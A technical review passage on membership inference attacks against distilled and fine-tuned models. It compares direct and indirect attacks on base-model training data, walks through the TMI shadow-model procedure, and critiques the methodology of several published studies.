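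Jagielski and colleagues looked for the student photographs that were most informative about whether a given record was in the teacher's training data. One such record was a picture of a red parrot labeled "bird". Only two of the ten most informative photographs showed birds. The others showed objects with similar red tones, which a teacher tended to rate as more bird-like if it had trained on the parrot. The attack determined with 73% accuracy whether the parrot had been in the teacher's data, using only the answers to these ten photographs.

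The parrot is an unusually clear case. The attack on the teacher's answers needed 4,000 shadow models, and it worked no better than chance until Jagielski and colleagues selected the informative photographs and used the score for the record's own label. Even then, it found only 0.1% of CIFAR-10 members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. When they put the duplicates back, the attack became more effective for teacher records with a near-copy in the student data. A developer who distils a model can therefore reduce the risk by first removing such copies from the student data.

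Despite the upper limit on inherited leakage, the attack on the student was more successful than the attack on the teacher's answers, which were the student's only source of information about the teacher's data. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training the student made the information easier to extract by interpolating between the answers. The same could happen in fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model contains no more information about x than its base model, but an attack that makes poor use of the base model's output might still do better on the fine-tuned model.

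Membership tests on a distilled language model can identify some of its teacher's training data. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, divided 11,000 instructions with human-written answers equally between teachers and students. They tried six distillation methods and ran seven membership tests on the resulting students. The AUC for the teacher's data ranged from 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the distillation method. When the tests were run directly on the teachers, the best test for each teacher had an AUC between 0.93 and 0.98.

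The drop in detection was much greater at a low false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, the seven tests found an average of 37% of members when run on the teacher, OPT-2.7B, but about 1.8% when run on its students. Random guessing would find 1%. Smaller students revealed less about membership than larger ones, but they performed worse at their tasks.

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that verbatim text passed from teacher to student even less often. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 12 billion weights on a million passages from the web, then used it as the teacher for a student with 1.4 billion weights. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the smaller model on the same passages without a teacher. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given 50 tokens of it, produced the next 50 exactly.

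By this measure, the teacher had memorized 0.33% of the passages, the ordinary small model 0.17%, and the student 0.07%. The student reproduced 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized and the ordinary small model had not. That number rose to 50 when the student trained on text generated by the teacher instead of on the teacher's probabilities. This riskier method is the one available to someone who can access the teacher only through an API that returns text.

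These students trained on the same passages as their teacher, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of the teacher's answers. In a further experiment, Borkar and colleagues removed from the distillation data the 706 passages that the student had memorized, then trained a new student with the same teacher, which had trained on all of them. The number of memorized passages fell from 706 to 4. Apparently, the teacher's answers about other text were not enough for the first student to memorize most of these passages, and it had to train on the passages themselves.

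The training examples most vulnerable to membership inference can differ from those a model is most likely to reproduce. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, student models leaked the most membership information about examples of creative writing, brainstorming and general questions. They reproduced the most text from classification examples and from questions about a supplied passage, where membership tests did poorly. A tester who finds no verbatim training text in a model's output therefore can't conclude that its training records are safe from membership inference.

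These experiments suggest that a teacher's answers can carry membership information, although usually much less than the teacher itself reveals. A fine-tuned model inherits the base model's weights, so it can retain more of this information. Nobody in these studies fine-tuned and distilled the same base model and attacked both results, so the studies don't show how much more. If a supplier distilled a model from an unreleased one, a lineage score near zero would not let a tester rule out a leak from the unreleased model's training data.

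### Calculating the leak in a simple case

Abascal and colleagues also analyse a problem simple enough to solve with a formula. A developer wants to estimate the average of a population but has only m records from it, plus a much larger number, n, from a related population. Each record is a list of d numbers. The numbers follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and their mean is μ in the large dataset and μ + ν in the small one. The length of ν, written ‖ν‖, measures how far apart the two populations are.

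The large dataset plays the part of the pretraining data, and the small one plays the part of the fine-tuning data. If their averages are x̄ and ȳ, the developer publishes the estimate

μ̂ = α·x̄ + (1 − α)·ȳ.

With α = 1, the developer publishes only the average of the pretraining data, which corresponds to releasing the base model. With α = 0, the pretraining data have no influence.

The attacker has a record, c, and wants to know whether it is one of the n pretraining records. The attacker knows μ and the expected value of the estimate, E[μ̂] = μ + (1 − α)ν, and calculates

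z = (μ̂ − E[μ̂]) · (c − μ).

If c is a member, it pulled the estimate slightly towards itself, so the two differences tend to point the same way and z tends to be positive. A member contributes (α/n)(c − μ) to the first bracket. Multiplying this by the second bracket gives α/n times the squared length of c − μ. That squared length is d on average, so a member's z has a mean of αd/n. A non-member had no effect on the estimate, so its z has a mean of 0.

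All the other records add noise. Each of the d numbers in the estimate has variance

v = α²/n + (1 − α)²/m,

where the first term comes from the pretraining data and the second from the fine-tuning data. The variance of z is dv for a non-member and dv + dα²/n² for a member. Abascal and colleagues give the last term as 2dα²/n², which seems to be a slip, but it is too small to affect any of the results here. With many dimensions z is close to normally distributed, which gives

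AUC = Φ( (αd/n) / √(2dv + dα²/n²) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t.

The distance between the populations doesn't appear in this formula, because the attacker has already subtracted its effect. It matters because it influences the developer's choice of α. The expected squared error of the estimate is

dv + α²‖ν‖².

A high α reduces the noise from having so few new records but biases the estimate towards the old population. To find the best compromise, set the derivative with respect to α to zero and divide by 2:

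d·(α/n − (1 − α)/m) + α‖ν‖² = 0.

Collecting the terms in α gives

α = (d/m) / (‖ν‖² + d/n + d/m).

With d = 12,000 (about the number of values in a 64 by 64 pixel colour image), n = 1,000 and m = 100, d/n is 12 and d/m is 120. For a shift of 5, the best α is 120 / (25 + 12 + 120), or about 0.76. The mean of z is then 9.2 for members and its standard deviation is 3.7, which gives an AUC of 0.96. The table gives the results for other shifts, along with the share of members that the attacker would find at an FPR of 0.1%.

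| What the developer publishes | α | Mean of z for members | Standard deviation of z | AUC | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining average only (direct attack) | 1 | 12.0 | 3.5 | 0.99 | 65% |
| Best estimate, no shift | 0.91 | 10.9 | 3.3 | 0.99 | 58% |
| Best estimate, shift of 5 | 0.76 | 9.2 | 3.7 | 0.96 | 27% |
| Best estimate, shift of 10 | 0.52 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 0.78 | 2.4% |
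| Best estimate, shift of 20 | 0.23 | 2.7 | 8.5 | 0.59 | 0.3% |

These values of n and m reproduce the AUCs of 0.96 and 0.78 that Abascal and colleagues report for shifts of 5 and 10, though they don't state the values they used.

The attack weakens for two reasons as the tasks become less similar. When the shift goes from 5 to 10, the developer relies less on the pretraining data, so the signal from each member falls by about a third. The estimate also depends more on the 100 fine-tuning records, and the noise rises by about half. The AUC falls only from 0.96 to 0.78, but the share of members that the attacker can identify with few false alarms falls by a factor of eleven.

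The size of the pretraining dataset also matters. At a shift of 5, with 10,000 pretraining records instead of 1,000, the AUC is 0.78 for the direct attack and 0.63 for the indirect one. Each record makes up a smaller share of the average, so even the published average of the pretraining data reveals less about it.

Most importantly, this calculation leaves out frozen layers. Every number in the estimate mixes old data with new, as if the developer had updated every weight in the network. With frozen features, the new data would affect only the output layer. Abascal and colleagues therefore describe their model as a worst case for the attacker.

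That description fits the updates, but the attacker in the calculation has more information than a real one would, because it sees all 12,000 numbers of the estimate and knows both expected values exactly. A customer querying a classifier fine-tuned on Caltech101 sees about a hundred probabilities and must use shadow models to estimate what a non-member would look like. The calculated AUC is therefore not a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve against a real network.

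A real network also has no setting that corresponds exactly to α. Abascal and colleagues compare α to the share of training epochs spent on pretraining. They fine-tuned their image models for a fifth as many epochs as they had pretrained them, which would make α about 0.83. But an epoch with a low learning rate changes the weights less than one with a high learning rate, and a network doesn't simply average its successive updates.

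Finally, each member in this calculation affects the estimate to about the same degree, because a record has 12,000 independent numbers and its squared distance from the mean is nearly always within 4% of 12,000. Real photographs and texts differ far more in how much they change a model, so a few of them could be at much greater risk even if the AUC were the same.

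## Testing for membership through a fine-tuned model

To detect inherited leakage in a real network, a tester needs shadow models to measure how membership in the pretraining data affects scores after fine-tuning. LiRA is the usual way to use shadow models, but it relies on a label the fine-tuned model may not have.

### Why LiRA needs a different label

LiRA uses the probability that a model gives to a record's correct label. A base model that recognizes 100 kinds of object has a correct label for each of its training photographs. After fine-tuning on pictures of pets, the model's only labels are breeds of cat and dog, so none of them is correct for a photograph of a bridge.

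Abascal and colleagues adapted LiRA by using the label to which the target model assigns the highest probability. The tester looks up that label's score in every fine-tuned shadow model and calculates the likelihood ratio as before, comparing the models whose pretraining data included the record with the rest.

The most probable label may be one that membership hardly affects, as "scissors" was for the dugong photograph. Even if it isn't, a tester who uses only that label ignores the evidence from the others. Suppose there are ten labels, and training on a record shifts the score of each by half a standard deviation. If the scores vary independently, a test using one label has an AUC of 0.64 and finds 0.5% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, while a test using all ten has an AUC of 0.87 and finds 6.6%. Real scores are correlated, so the gain will differ. In the image experiments with frozen features,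 using every label found 7 to 15 times as many members at this FPR as adapted LiRA did.

Abascal and colleagues rejected fitting a single normal distribution to all the scores at once because the probabilities add up to 1. Any one probability therefore follows from the others, so the scores have one fewer degree of freedom than the distribution requires. Leaving out one label would fix this, but they considered the choice of label arbitrary. The fit would also be difficult in practice, because for 100 scores the tester would have to estimate 5,050 variances and covariances from a few dozen models.

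### The TMI procedure

Transfer Membership Inference (TMI) makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The tester trains a classifier to recognize the effect of membership on the whole list of scores. For one record x, the audit runs as follows:

1. Draw a random half of a dataset that resembles the target's pretraining data.
2. Train a shadow base model on that half, using the target's architecture and training procedure.
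3. Fine-tune the shadow base model on a random sample that resembles the target's fine-tuning data, updating the same layers as the target's developer did.
4. Repeat the first three steps with new random samples, noting which base models trained on x.
5. Query every fine-tuned shadow model on x and keep the probabilities for all the labels.
6. Convert each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)). Mark the resulting score vector 1 if the shadow model's pretraining data included x, and 0 if not.
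7. Train a small classifier to tell the two kinds of vector apart.
8. Query the target model on x, convert its probabilities in the same way, and apply the classifier. Its output, between 0 and 1, is the membership score for x.

Abascal and colleagues trained 129 models in this way for each pretraining dataset. They held one out as the target and used the other 128 as shadow models, about 64 of which had trained on any given photograph. They queried each model on eight randomly flipped or cropped copies of the photograph, so the shadow models produced 1,024 score vectors per photograph, about half of them from models that had trained on it. They repeated this with a different target each time, for 128 targets in all.

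The tests used 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and 2,000 from Tiny ImageNet. Even the smaller test produced 128,000 guesses, roughly 64,000 of them about non-members. A false-positive rate of 0.1% therefore means about 64 false alarms, which is enough to estimate the rate reasonably well, although guesses about the same photograph are not independent.

Pretraining the shadow models takes a lot of computation. Each one trains on half the data, so 128 of them need about as much computation as 64 full pretraining runs. If the base model took a month to pretrain, the audit would take more than five years on the same machines. The tester has to pretrain the shadow models only once, because the same ones can be used to test every record, and each new record needs only a new small classifier.

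Abascal and colleagues normally used a small neural network, but logistic regression or another simple classifier did almost as well. Using 16 copies of each photograph instead of eight improved the results but made the attack six times slower.

TMI can also work when the target returns only its most probable labels and their probabilities, provided the tester knows the full list of labels. If the top five of 20 labels have a combined probability of 0.90, the tester divides the remaining 0.10 equally among the other 15. TMI still did better than adapted LiRA when the target returned only the top label's probability.

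Abascal and colleagues released scripts only for the CIFAR experiments, so anyone auditing a language model has to write much of the test themselves. The journal that published their paper marks its code as "Reproduced".

### Differences that look like membership

The classifier in step 7 will use any difference between the two kinds of score vector. In the image experiments, membership is the only systematic difference, because the same photograph is a member for half of the shadow models and a non-member for the rest. A tester who can't pretrain models has to compare two different sets of records, which may differ in ways other than membership.

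Suppose a tester labels news articles published before the end of a web crawl as members and later articles as non-members, then trains a classifier to predict these labels from the scores of a fine-tuned model that sorts news by subject. If an election took place after the crawl, the later articles will get higher scores for "politics", and the classifier will learn that a high politics score means non-membership. It would learn the same rule even if the base model had trained on none of the articles.

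A blind baseline can detect this problem. It is a classifier that tries to separate the two groups by their texts alone, without querying the model. If it does as well as the attack, the attack's success is not evidence of a leak. A tester can also run the attack on a model whose base model was trained on neither group, where any success must come from a difference between the groups. The best remedy is available only to the developer, who can set aside a random sample of the data before pretraining and use it as the non-members.

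Unnoticed overlap with the fine-tuning data can also produce a false signal. For example, a test set might have 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, with 50 of the members also in the fine-tuning data. A test that detects only those 50 has a TPR of 5% and no false positives, even if its signal comes entirely from fine-tuning. Neither random noise in the results nor a larger sample would reveal the mistake.

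Abascal and colleagues avoided overlap between the pretraining and fine-tuning data in their CIFAR experiments. One fine-tuning task was to sort CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broader categories, using none of the photographs from pretraining. The other task used CIFAR-10, which has no classes in common with CIFAR-100.

### Testing a public model that is too expensive to retrain

For language models, Abascal and colleagues used a version of TMI that takes less compute. The tester only fine-tunes copies of one public base model, each on a different random sample. Because all the copies have the same pretraining data, a passage is a member for every copy or for none, so the tester can't train a separate classifier for each passage. Instead, the tester has to train a single classifier on many passages whose membership is already known.

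The base model was Transformer-XL, which has 283 million weights. It was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million tokens and published training, validation and test splits. Abascal and colleagues fine-tuned the last third of the weights for one epoch, either to sort texts from DBpedia, a project that extracts information from Wikipedia, into 14 categories or to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics.

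They tested about 2,600 Wikipedia passages. A nearest-neighbour classifier compared the target's score vector with those from the shadow models and calculated the share of the k most similar vectors that came from members. With 64 shadow models, it found 3.4% of members at an FPR of 0.1% after fine-tuning on DBpedia and 2.6% after fine-tuning on Yahoo Answers. The AUCs were about 0.67 and 0.59, respectively. With 16 shadow models and k set to 16, it found 2.6% and 1.1% of members.

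Abascal and colleagues attribute the lower results for Yahoo Answers to the dataset being less similar to the pretraining data. But the attacker also gets fewer scores from the Yahoo model, 10 instead of 14, which may explain some of the gap.

These results are much less reliable than those for images. WikiText-103 has more than 28,000 articles in its training split but only 60 each in its validation and test splits. If half of the passages were non-members, those 120 articles supplied an average of about 11 each. A classifier could do well by learning the subjects of these few articles.

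The classifier could also have gotten some answers right by matching passages to copies in its training data. Abascal and colleagues describe training it on the score vectors of all the test passages, and they don't mention holding any out. If they held none out, the training data already contained 64 vectors for each passage, all labeled with the correct answer, and the target's vector for that passage would tend to be close to them. The classifier usually did better when k equaled the number of shadow models, which is the number of vectors each passage contributed, than when k was larger. That is consistent with matching but doesn't prove it, and with an AUC of only 0.67, matching can't have worked very often. A tester who repeats the experiment should train the classifier on one set of articles and test it on another.

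Overlap is probably a smaller problem here. DBpedia and WikiText-103 both draw on Wikipedia, and Abascal and colleagues don't mention checking for shared text. But they fine-tuned each DBpedia model on only 10,000 of the 560,000 available training texts, or less than 2%. The attack also did better than chance with Yahoo Answers, which doesn't come from Wikipedia.

The small number of non-members, about 1,300, also limits precision. An FPR of 0.1% allows only one false alarm per target model, so moving the threshold past a single passage could noticeably change the TPR. The experiment shows that the procedure is affordable, but it is weak evidence of how much a fine-tuned language model leaks.

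### Language encoders and their output

In *Inside the Black Box*, Xin, Li and colleagues (2024) reported much higher success rates without training any shadow models. They attacked BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four public language encoders that turn text into representations for other layers to use. They added output layers to each encoder and fine-tuned the whole model for tasks such as rating reviews, finding names in a text, and answering questions about a passage.

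The attacker sees only the fine-tuned model's output and doesn't know which encoder is inside, but has 30,000 passages known to be in the pretraining data, taken from Wikipedia and a collection of novels called BooksCorpus. The attacker queries the model on these passages and on a set of non-members, then trains a small neural network to tell the two kinds of output apart.

For models based on BERT, precision was about 0.77 and recall (the same as TPR) was 0.79 on text classification. On the other two kinds of task, precision was about 0.87 and recall was 0.86 and 0.87. These figures come from a pool with equal numbers of members and non-members, and they imply an FPR of about 13% for finding names. If only 1% of the candidates were members, about 6% of those the attacker identified as members would actually be members.

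The choice of non-members is a more serious problem. The members came from an encyclopedia and novels, whereas the non-members came from film reviews and sets of sentences written to test language models. A blind baseline could probably separate many of them without using the model.

Xin and colleagues recognized this risk and tried two other sets of non-members. One was STORIES, a collection of story-like web text that resembles BooksCorpus. The other was a set of GPT-3.5 paraphrases of 10,000 of the pretraining passages. The table gives the attack's accuracy; guessing would score 50%.

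| Fine-tuning task | Scores in the output | Accuracy with STORIES | Accuracy with paraphrases, across the four encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 64% | 55–60% |
| News topics (AG's News) | 4 | 92% | 58–82% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 5 | 80% | 59–80% |
| Names in text (CoNLL2003) | 9 | 84% | 73–88% |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 2 per token | 92% | 83–94% |

The paraphrases cover the same topics as the originals but differ in form. In the examples that Xin and colleagues print, the original passages are nearly all in lower case, and several have lost most of their punctuation, while the paraphrases have ordinary capitals and commas. An attack could tell the two apart by formatting, or by the style of GPT-3.5, without detecting membership.

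Xin and colleagues argue that the distributions are close enough to make this unlikely. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, the paraphrases scored 0.91 against the pretraining passages, compared with 0.80 for other passages drawn at random from Wikipedia. But a paraphrase is bound to be closer in meaning to its original than an unrelated article, so this comparison doesn't establish that the model would respond to the paraphrases and the pretraining passages in the same way if it had trained on neither.

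Some of their other results also fit the idea that the attack partly detects the type of text. Recall fell noticeably when the attacker knew members from only one of the two pretraining sources and the test used the other. The attack's accuracy was 82% when they fine-tuned every layer of BERT on Yelp reviews and 83% when they trained only the output layer. This could mean that pretraining leaves a trace that survives full fine-tuning, or equally that reviews and encyclopedia articles produce different output however the model was fine-tuned.

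The attack's accuracy tended to rise with the number of scores in the output. To examine this, Xin and colleagues removed classes from the Yelp task while keeping the amount of fine-tuning data constant, and the attack did worse. A longer output gives the attacker more information about membership, if there is any to find, but also about the kind of text being tested.

The SQuAD results are also weakened by an overlap in sources, since SQuAD's questions are about Wikipedia articles and many of the members came from Wikipedia. Some member passages may have been in the fine-tuning data too, and Xin and colleagues don't describe a check for this. An encoder pretrained on neither Wikipedia nor BooksCorpus would have been a useful control. Without one, the high accuracies are an upper limit on what the attack learned about membership.

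### Comparing hidden layers

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, describe an attack that needs much more access. They call the base model the teacher and the fine-tuned model the student, although no distillation takes place. The attack targets the teacher's training data, so it tests for inherited leakage. The attacker can't query the teacher but can read the student's hidden representations. One table labels the approach "black-box", but the method as described needs more than output probabilities. They justify this access by supposing that the attacker is an insider or has broken into the system.

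The attacker first trains a shadow model from scratch on data like the student's fine-tuning data, so the shadow model inherits nothing from the teacher. The attacker then runs the same images through the student and the shadow model and subtracts one set of hidden representations from the other. Wu and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of the teacher's training data and use it as an example of a member of that data. Their examples of non-members are the student's representations of random noise. To classify a new image, the attacker measures the distances between its representation and these examples and compares them with thresholds set at the median distances.

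Unlike TMI, this method never compares a model that trained on an image with one that didn't. The difference between the student and the shadow model reflects everything the student inherited, from edge detectors to object categories. It isn't obvious why that difference should resemble the effect of training on one image.

The teacher was an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and Wu and colleagues kept roughly the first half of its layers frozen during fine-tuning. With ResNet50, a common image network, they reported these results:

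| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 58.1% | 0.642 | 0.724 | 0.675 |
| Flowers102 | 63.2% | 0.681 | 0.751 | 0.696 |
| Cats vs Dogs | 72.8% | 0.785 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

Wu and colleagues say they split their datasets evenly into members and non-members, with no overlap. If the non-members were ImageNet photographs that the teacher hadn't trained on, the test passes the check for differences between the groups. The fine-tuning data came from other sources, so large-scale overlap is unlikely, though near-duplicates remain possible.

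The reported numbers are harder to accept. In an evenly balanced test with two possible answers, a precision of 0.785 and a recall of 0.773 would give an accuracy of about 78%, not the reported 72.8%. The other two rows have similar gaps. The attack's third possible answer, membership in the fine-tuning data, may explain the discrepancy, but the paper doesn't give that explanation. A separate experiment on freezing layers reports an accuracy of 66.4% for what appears to be the same Cats vs Dogs setup. However, accuracy in that experiment rose from 63.7% to 80.9% as Wu and colleagues froze more of the network, which agrees with TMI's results.

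The study is also older than its date suggests. According to Wuhan University (2024), a journal accepted it in June 2024. A Chinese-language paper on differences between feature vectors in transfer learning, *面向迁移学习中特征向量差异性的成员推理攻击*, describes a very similar method and reports the same three accuracies, so the two papers should count as one result.

### When a test finds nothing

A negative result may only mean that the attack was weak. In September 2020, Zou and colleagues concluded from a failed attack that fine-tuned models don't leak membership in their base model's data. A month later, *FaceLeaks* (2020) reported an AUC of up to 0.71 for an attack with the same goal, also using only queries to the fine-tuned model. This contradicts Zou and colleagues' general conclusion, but doesn't prove that their own models leaked, because the two papers used different models and data.

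Wu and colleagues compared attacks on the same models, which is a fairer test. On Cats vs Dogs, their method was 72.8% accurate, while the older method of Zou and colleagues was 53.9% accurate. On CIFAR-100, the older method was 47.8% accurate, slightly worse than guessing. Whatever the problems with Wu and colleagues' figures, an auditor who used only the older method would probably have declared the CIFAR-100 model safe.

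Averaging an attack's accuracy over records that are hard to detect can also hide a leak. *Membership inference attacks against transfer learning for generalized model* used anomaly detection to find unusual records and attacked only those. The attack's precision was 83.15% against a flower classifier fine-tuned from a model pretrained on Caltech101. This figure covers only the selected records, so it can't be compared directly with an average accuracy over all records.

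*Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* criticizes earlier assessments of fine-tuned models for using only a small subset of the available attacks. Most tests of inherited leakage have the same limitation. They also involve image classifiers or language models with at most a few hundred million weights, all from 2024 or earlier, so they don't measure current systems. Using them to judge whether a large language model is safe or unsafe requires a lot of extrapolation.

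A tester can check whether a negative result is informative by also running the attack on a model that should leak. For example, the developer could pretrain a small model with the same architecture, repeat a few records many times in its training data, and fine-tune only its output layer. If the attack can't detect even those records, its failure on the real model is very little evidence of privacy. If the attack detects them easily, the tester can reduce the repetitions and update more layers until the attack fails, then report the settings at which it failed along with the result.

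## How the indirect attack compares with attacking the base model directly

The best possible indirect attack can't do better than the best possible direct one, provided that the choice of fine-tuning data doesn't itself reveal what was in the pretraining data. In experiments on image models, indirect attacks have found between 3% and 56% as many members as direct attacks did at a low false-positive rate. Indirect attacks can reveal less about the pretraining data of large language models, because even direct attacks on that data usually do little better than guessing.

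### The limit in principle

Let a be 1 if the record x was in the pretraining data and 0 if it wasn't. Pretraining produces the base weights θ. The developer then fine-tunes them using data D and random choices R, such as the order of the examples. The result is the fine-tuned model

φ = F(θ, D, R).

The argument needs one assumption: for any given θ, the choice of D and R doesn't depend on a.

Now take any indirect test T, which examines only φ. Someone who has θ can turn it into a direct test:

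1. Choose new fine-tuning data D′ and new random choices R′ in the same way as the developer did.
2. Fine-tune the base model to get φ′ = F(θ, D′, R′).
3. Run T on φ′ and report its answer.

Whether x is a member or not, φ′ has the same distribution as φ, so the direct test has the same TPR and FPR as T. This holds for every indirect test, so at every FPR the best direct test has a TPR at least as high as the best indirect one. This is a case of the data processing inequality, the result in information theory that processing a signal can't add information about its source.

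Even an attacker who has both models gains nothing from the fine-tuned one. The most powerful test uses the likelihood ratio, which for an attacker with both models is

p(θ, φ | a = 1) / p(θ, φ | a = 0) = [p(θ | a = 1) · p(φ | θ)] / [p(θ | a = 0) · p(φ | θ)] = p(θ | a = 1) / p(θ | a = 0).

The fine-tuned model cancels out, so if the base weights are already public, a fine-tuned version gives an ideal attacker no new information about the pretraining data. The same applies to the audit of pretraining after fine-tuning that Marek and colleagues propose, in which the auditor has both models and knows that x is not in the fine-tuning data. An ideal auditor would do equally well with the base model alone. If a real auditor does better with both, the direct attack on the base model must be leaving some information unused.

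Xin and colleagues use the same principle to explain what they saw in their language encoders. They plotted BERT's representations of 1,000 pretraining passages and 1,000 other texts. The two groups were less distinct after fine-tuning on news articles, and even less distinct in the classifier's final output. The groups also differed in style and subject, so the plots don't show how much of the difference was due to membership.

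### Where practice departs from the limit

In practice, an indirect attack can beat a direct one that makes poor use of the base model. This is why Jagielski and colleagues' attack on distilled students did better than their attack on the teacher's answers. Fine-tuning can also make a language model reproduce training text again after it had stopped doing so. In both cases the information was already in the original weights, and the later training only made it easier to extract.

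The proof also assumes that the direct attacker has the base model's weights. Someone who can only query the base model through a filter may be unable to copy the fine-tuning, and may see less than customers of a fine-tuned version. Marek and colleagues note that closed models such as GPT-4 don't return the detailed token probabilities that strong membership tests need. If a company fine-tuned such a model and returned these probabilities to its customers, the customers could learn things about the pretraining data that they couldn't learn through the base model's interface.

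Finally, the fine-tuned model can leak more than the base model when the developer chooses the fine-tuning data based on the pretraining data. Suppose a developer splits a collection of photographs in two, pretrains on one half and fine-tunes on the other. Anyone who detects a photograph in the fine-tuning data then knows that it was not in the pretraining data, even if pretraining left no trace. Or suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model to refuse requests for certain articles because they were in the web crawl. The refusals would then reveal which articles the crawl contained.

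One of Abascal and colleagues' experiments may violate the assumption too. When they fine-tuned on coarse CIFAR-100 labels (the 20 broad categories), they excluded the pretraining photographs from the fine-tuning data, but their description doesn't make clear whether that data included any of the test's non-members. If it did, the indirect attack had information that the direct attack lacked.

### Direct and indirect results for image models

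Abascal and colleagues ran LiRA on their base models to see how much worse an attacker does with only the fine-tuned model. The indirect results in the table come from TMI, their attack that uses the scores for all the labels. Guessing would find 0.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1% and 1% at an FPR of 1%.

| Pretraining data | Model attacked | Weights updated in fine-tuning | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
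|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Base model (direct) | – | 15.6% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuned on coarse CIFAR-100 labels | Output layer only | 5.7% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | Output layer only | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | 62% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | 90% | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuned on pet breeds | All | 0.5% | 2.6% |
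| Tiny ImageNet | Base model (direct) | – | 37.2% | 60.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Fine-tuned on Caltech 101 | Output layer only | 20.7% | 41.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Fine-tuned on Caltech 101 | 34% | 11.0% | 26.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Fine-tuned on Caltech 101 | 96% | 7.7% | 20.6% |

(The original paper's table labels the last two rows as CIFAR-10, but its text makes clear that they are for Caltech 101.)

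Every indirect attack did better than random guessing and worse than the direct attack on the same base model. Even the result for pet breeds is unlikely to be due to chance. With about 64,000 guesses about members, a TPR of 0.5% means about 320 correct identifications, compared with about 64 from random guessing.

On the coarse labels, the indirect attack found 5.7% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 15.6% for the direct attack, a drop of nearly two-thirds. The AUC fell only from 0.83 to 0.78, so a reader who saw only the AUC might underestimate how much fine-tuning protected members.

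The AUC is the average TPR over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and those below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of that range. If the gap of 9.9 percentage points held at every FPR below 0.1%, it would lower the AUC by only 0.0001. Nearly all of the difference in AUC comes from higher false-positive rates, where the attacker's guesses are much less certain. With Caltech 101 and frozen features, the indirect attack's AUC was 0.914, within 6% of the direct attack's, although it found only 56% as many members at an FPR of 0.1%.

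Finding fewer members matters most to an attacker who has to search a large pool. If 1% of the candidates are members and the false positive rate is 0.1%, about 61% of the photographs that the direct attack on the CIFAR-100 models flags would be members. For the indirect attack, the figure would be about 37% with coarse labels, 17% with CIFAR-10 and frozen features, and 5% with pet breeds.

These gaps depend both on what fine-tuning removed and on how well each attack uses the information available to it. On the same coarse-label models, the adapted version of LiRA, which uses only the most probable label, found 0.7% of members where TMI found 5.7%. A tester with only adapted LiRA would have concluded that fine-tuning removed over 95% of the direct attack's success. On the pet models, adapted LiRA found 0.08%, no better than guessing, so the same tester would have reported no leak.

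The direct attack could also be improved, since LiRA uses only the score for the correct label. In principle, the upper bound on TMI is set by the best possible direct attack, not by LiRA, as Abascal and colleagues describe it. On coarse labels, TMI found about as many members as direct LiRA at an FPR of around 5%. That could mean that fine-tuning preserved nearly all the information relevant at that threshold, or that LiRA missed some of the information available from the base model.

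### Similarity, updated weights and length of fine-tuning

Some fine-tuned models may have leaked less than others because of how similar the new task was to the old one, how many of the weights the developer updated, or how long the fine-tuning lasted. The image experiments only partly separate these factors.

The evidence on updated weights is the clearest, because the base models, the new task and the number of epochs stayed the same. With Caltech 101, updating 34% of the weights lowered the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 20.7% to 11.0%, and updating 96% lowered it to 7.7%. With CIFAR-10, the TPR fell from 2.0% to 1.1% when 62% of the weights were updated and stayed there when 90% were. In both cases, most of the drop came from unfreezing the last layers before the output, so it was not proportional to the share of weights updated. Those layers also have the most influence on the scores that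 the attacker sees.

The drop might be smaller for other developers' models. Abascal and colleagues trained the unfrozen weights with the same procedure as in pretraining, though for fewer epochs. Developers often fine-tune with a lower learning rate, which changes the weights less and would probably preserve more of the trace.

Comparing the coarse labels with CIFAR-10 best shows the effect of task similarity, since both tasks used the same base models with frozen features. The TPR was 5.7% for the coarse labels, which group the classes the base model had learned, and 2.0% for CIFAR-10, which has different classes. But the coarse-label models also returned 20 scores instead of 10, which gives the attacker more information.

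Similarity between the pretraining and fine-tuning data can't explain the differences between base models. The indirect attack kept 56% of the direct attack's success on the Caltech 101 task, which used a different dataset from pretraining, but only 37% on the task with coarse CIFAR-100 labels. The Tiny ImageNet models had a larger architecture, were trained for 200 passes over their pretraining data instead of 100, and returned about a hundred scores after fine-tuning. Any of these differences could have helped the attacker.

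The pet-breed result reflects both a dissimilar task and an update to every layer. Abascal and colleagues updated every layer because a model with frozen CIFAR-100 features could barely tell breeds apart. The fairest comparison is with the CIFAR-10 models in which they updated 90% of the weights. The TPR was 1.1% for those models and 0.5% for the pet models, so the dissimilar task may have roughly halved the attacker's remaining success. However, the datasets also differ in size, with about 7,400 photographs of pets and 60,000 in CIFAR-10. If both sets of models were trained on a similar share of the photographs, the pet models went through far fewer updates in the same number of epochs.

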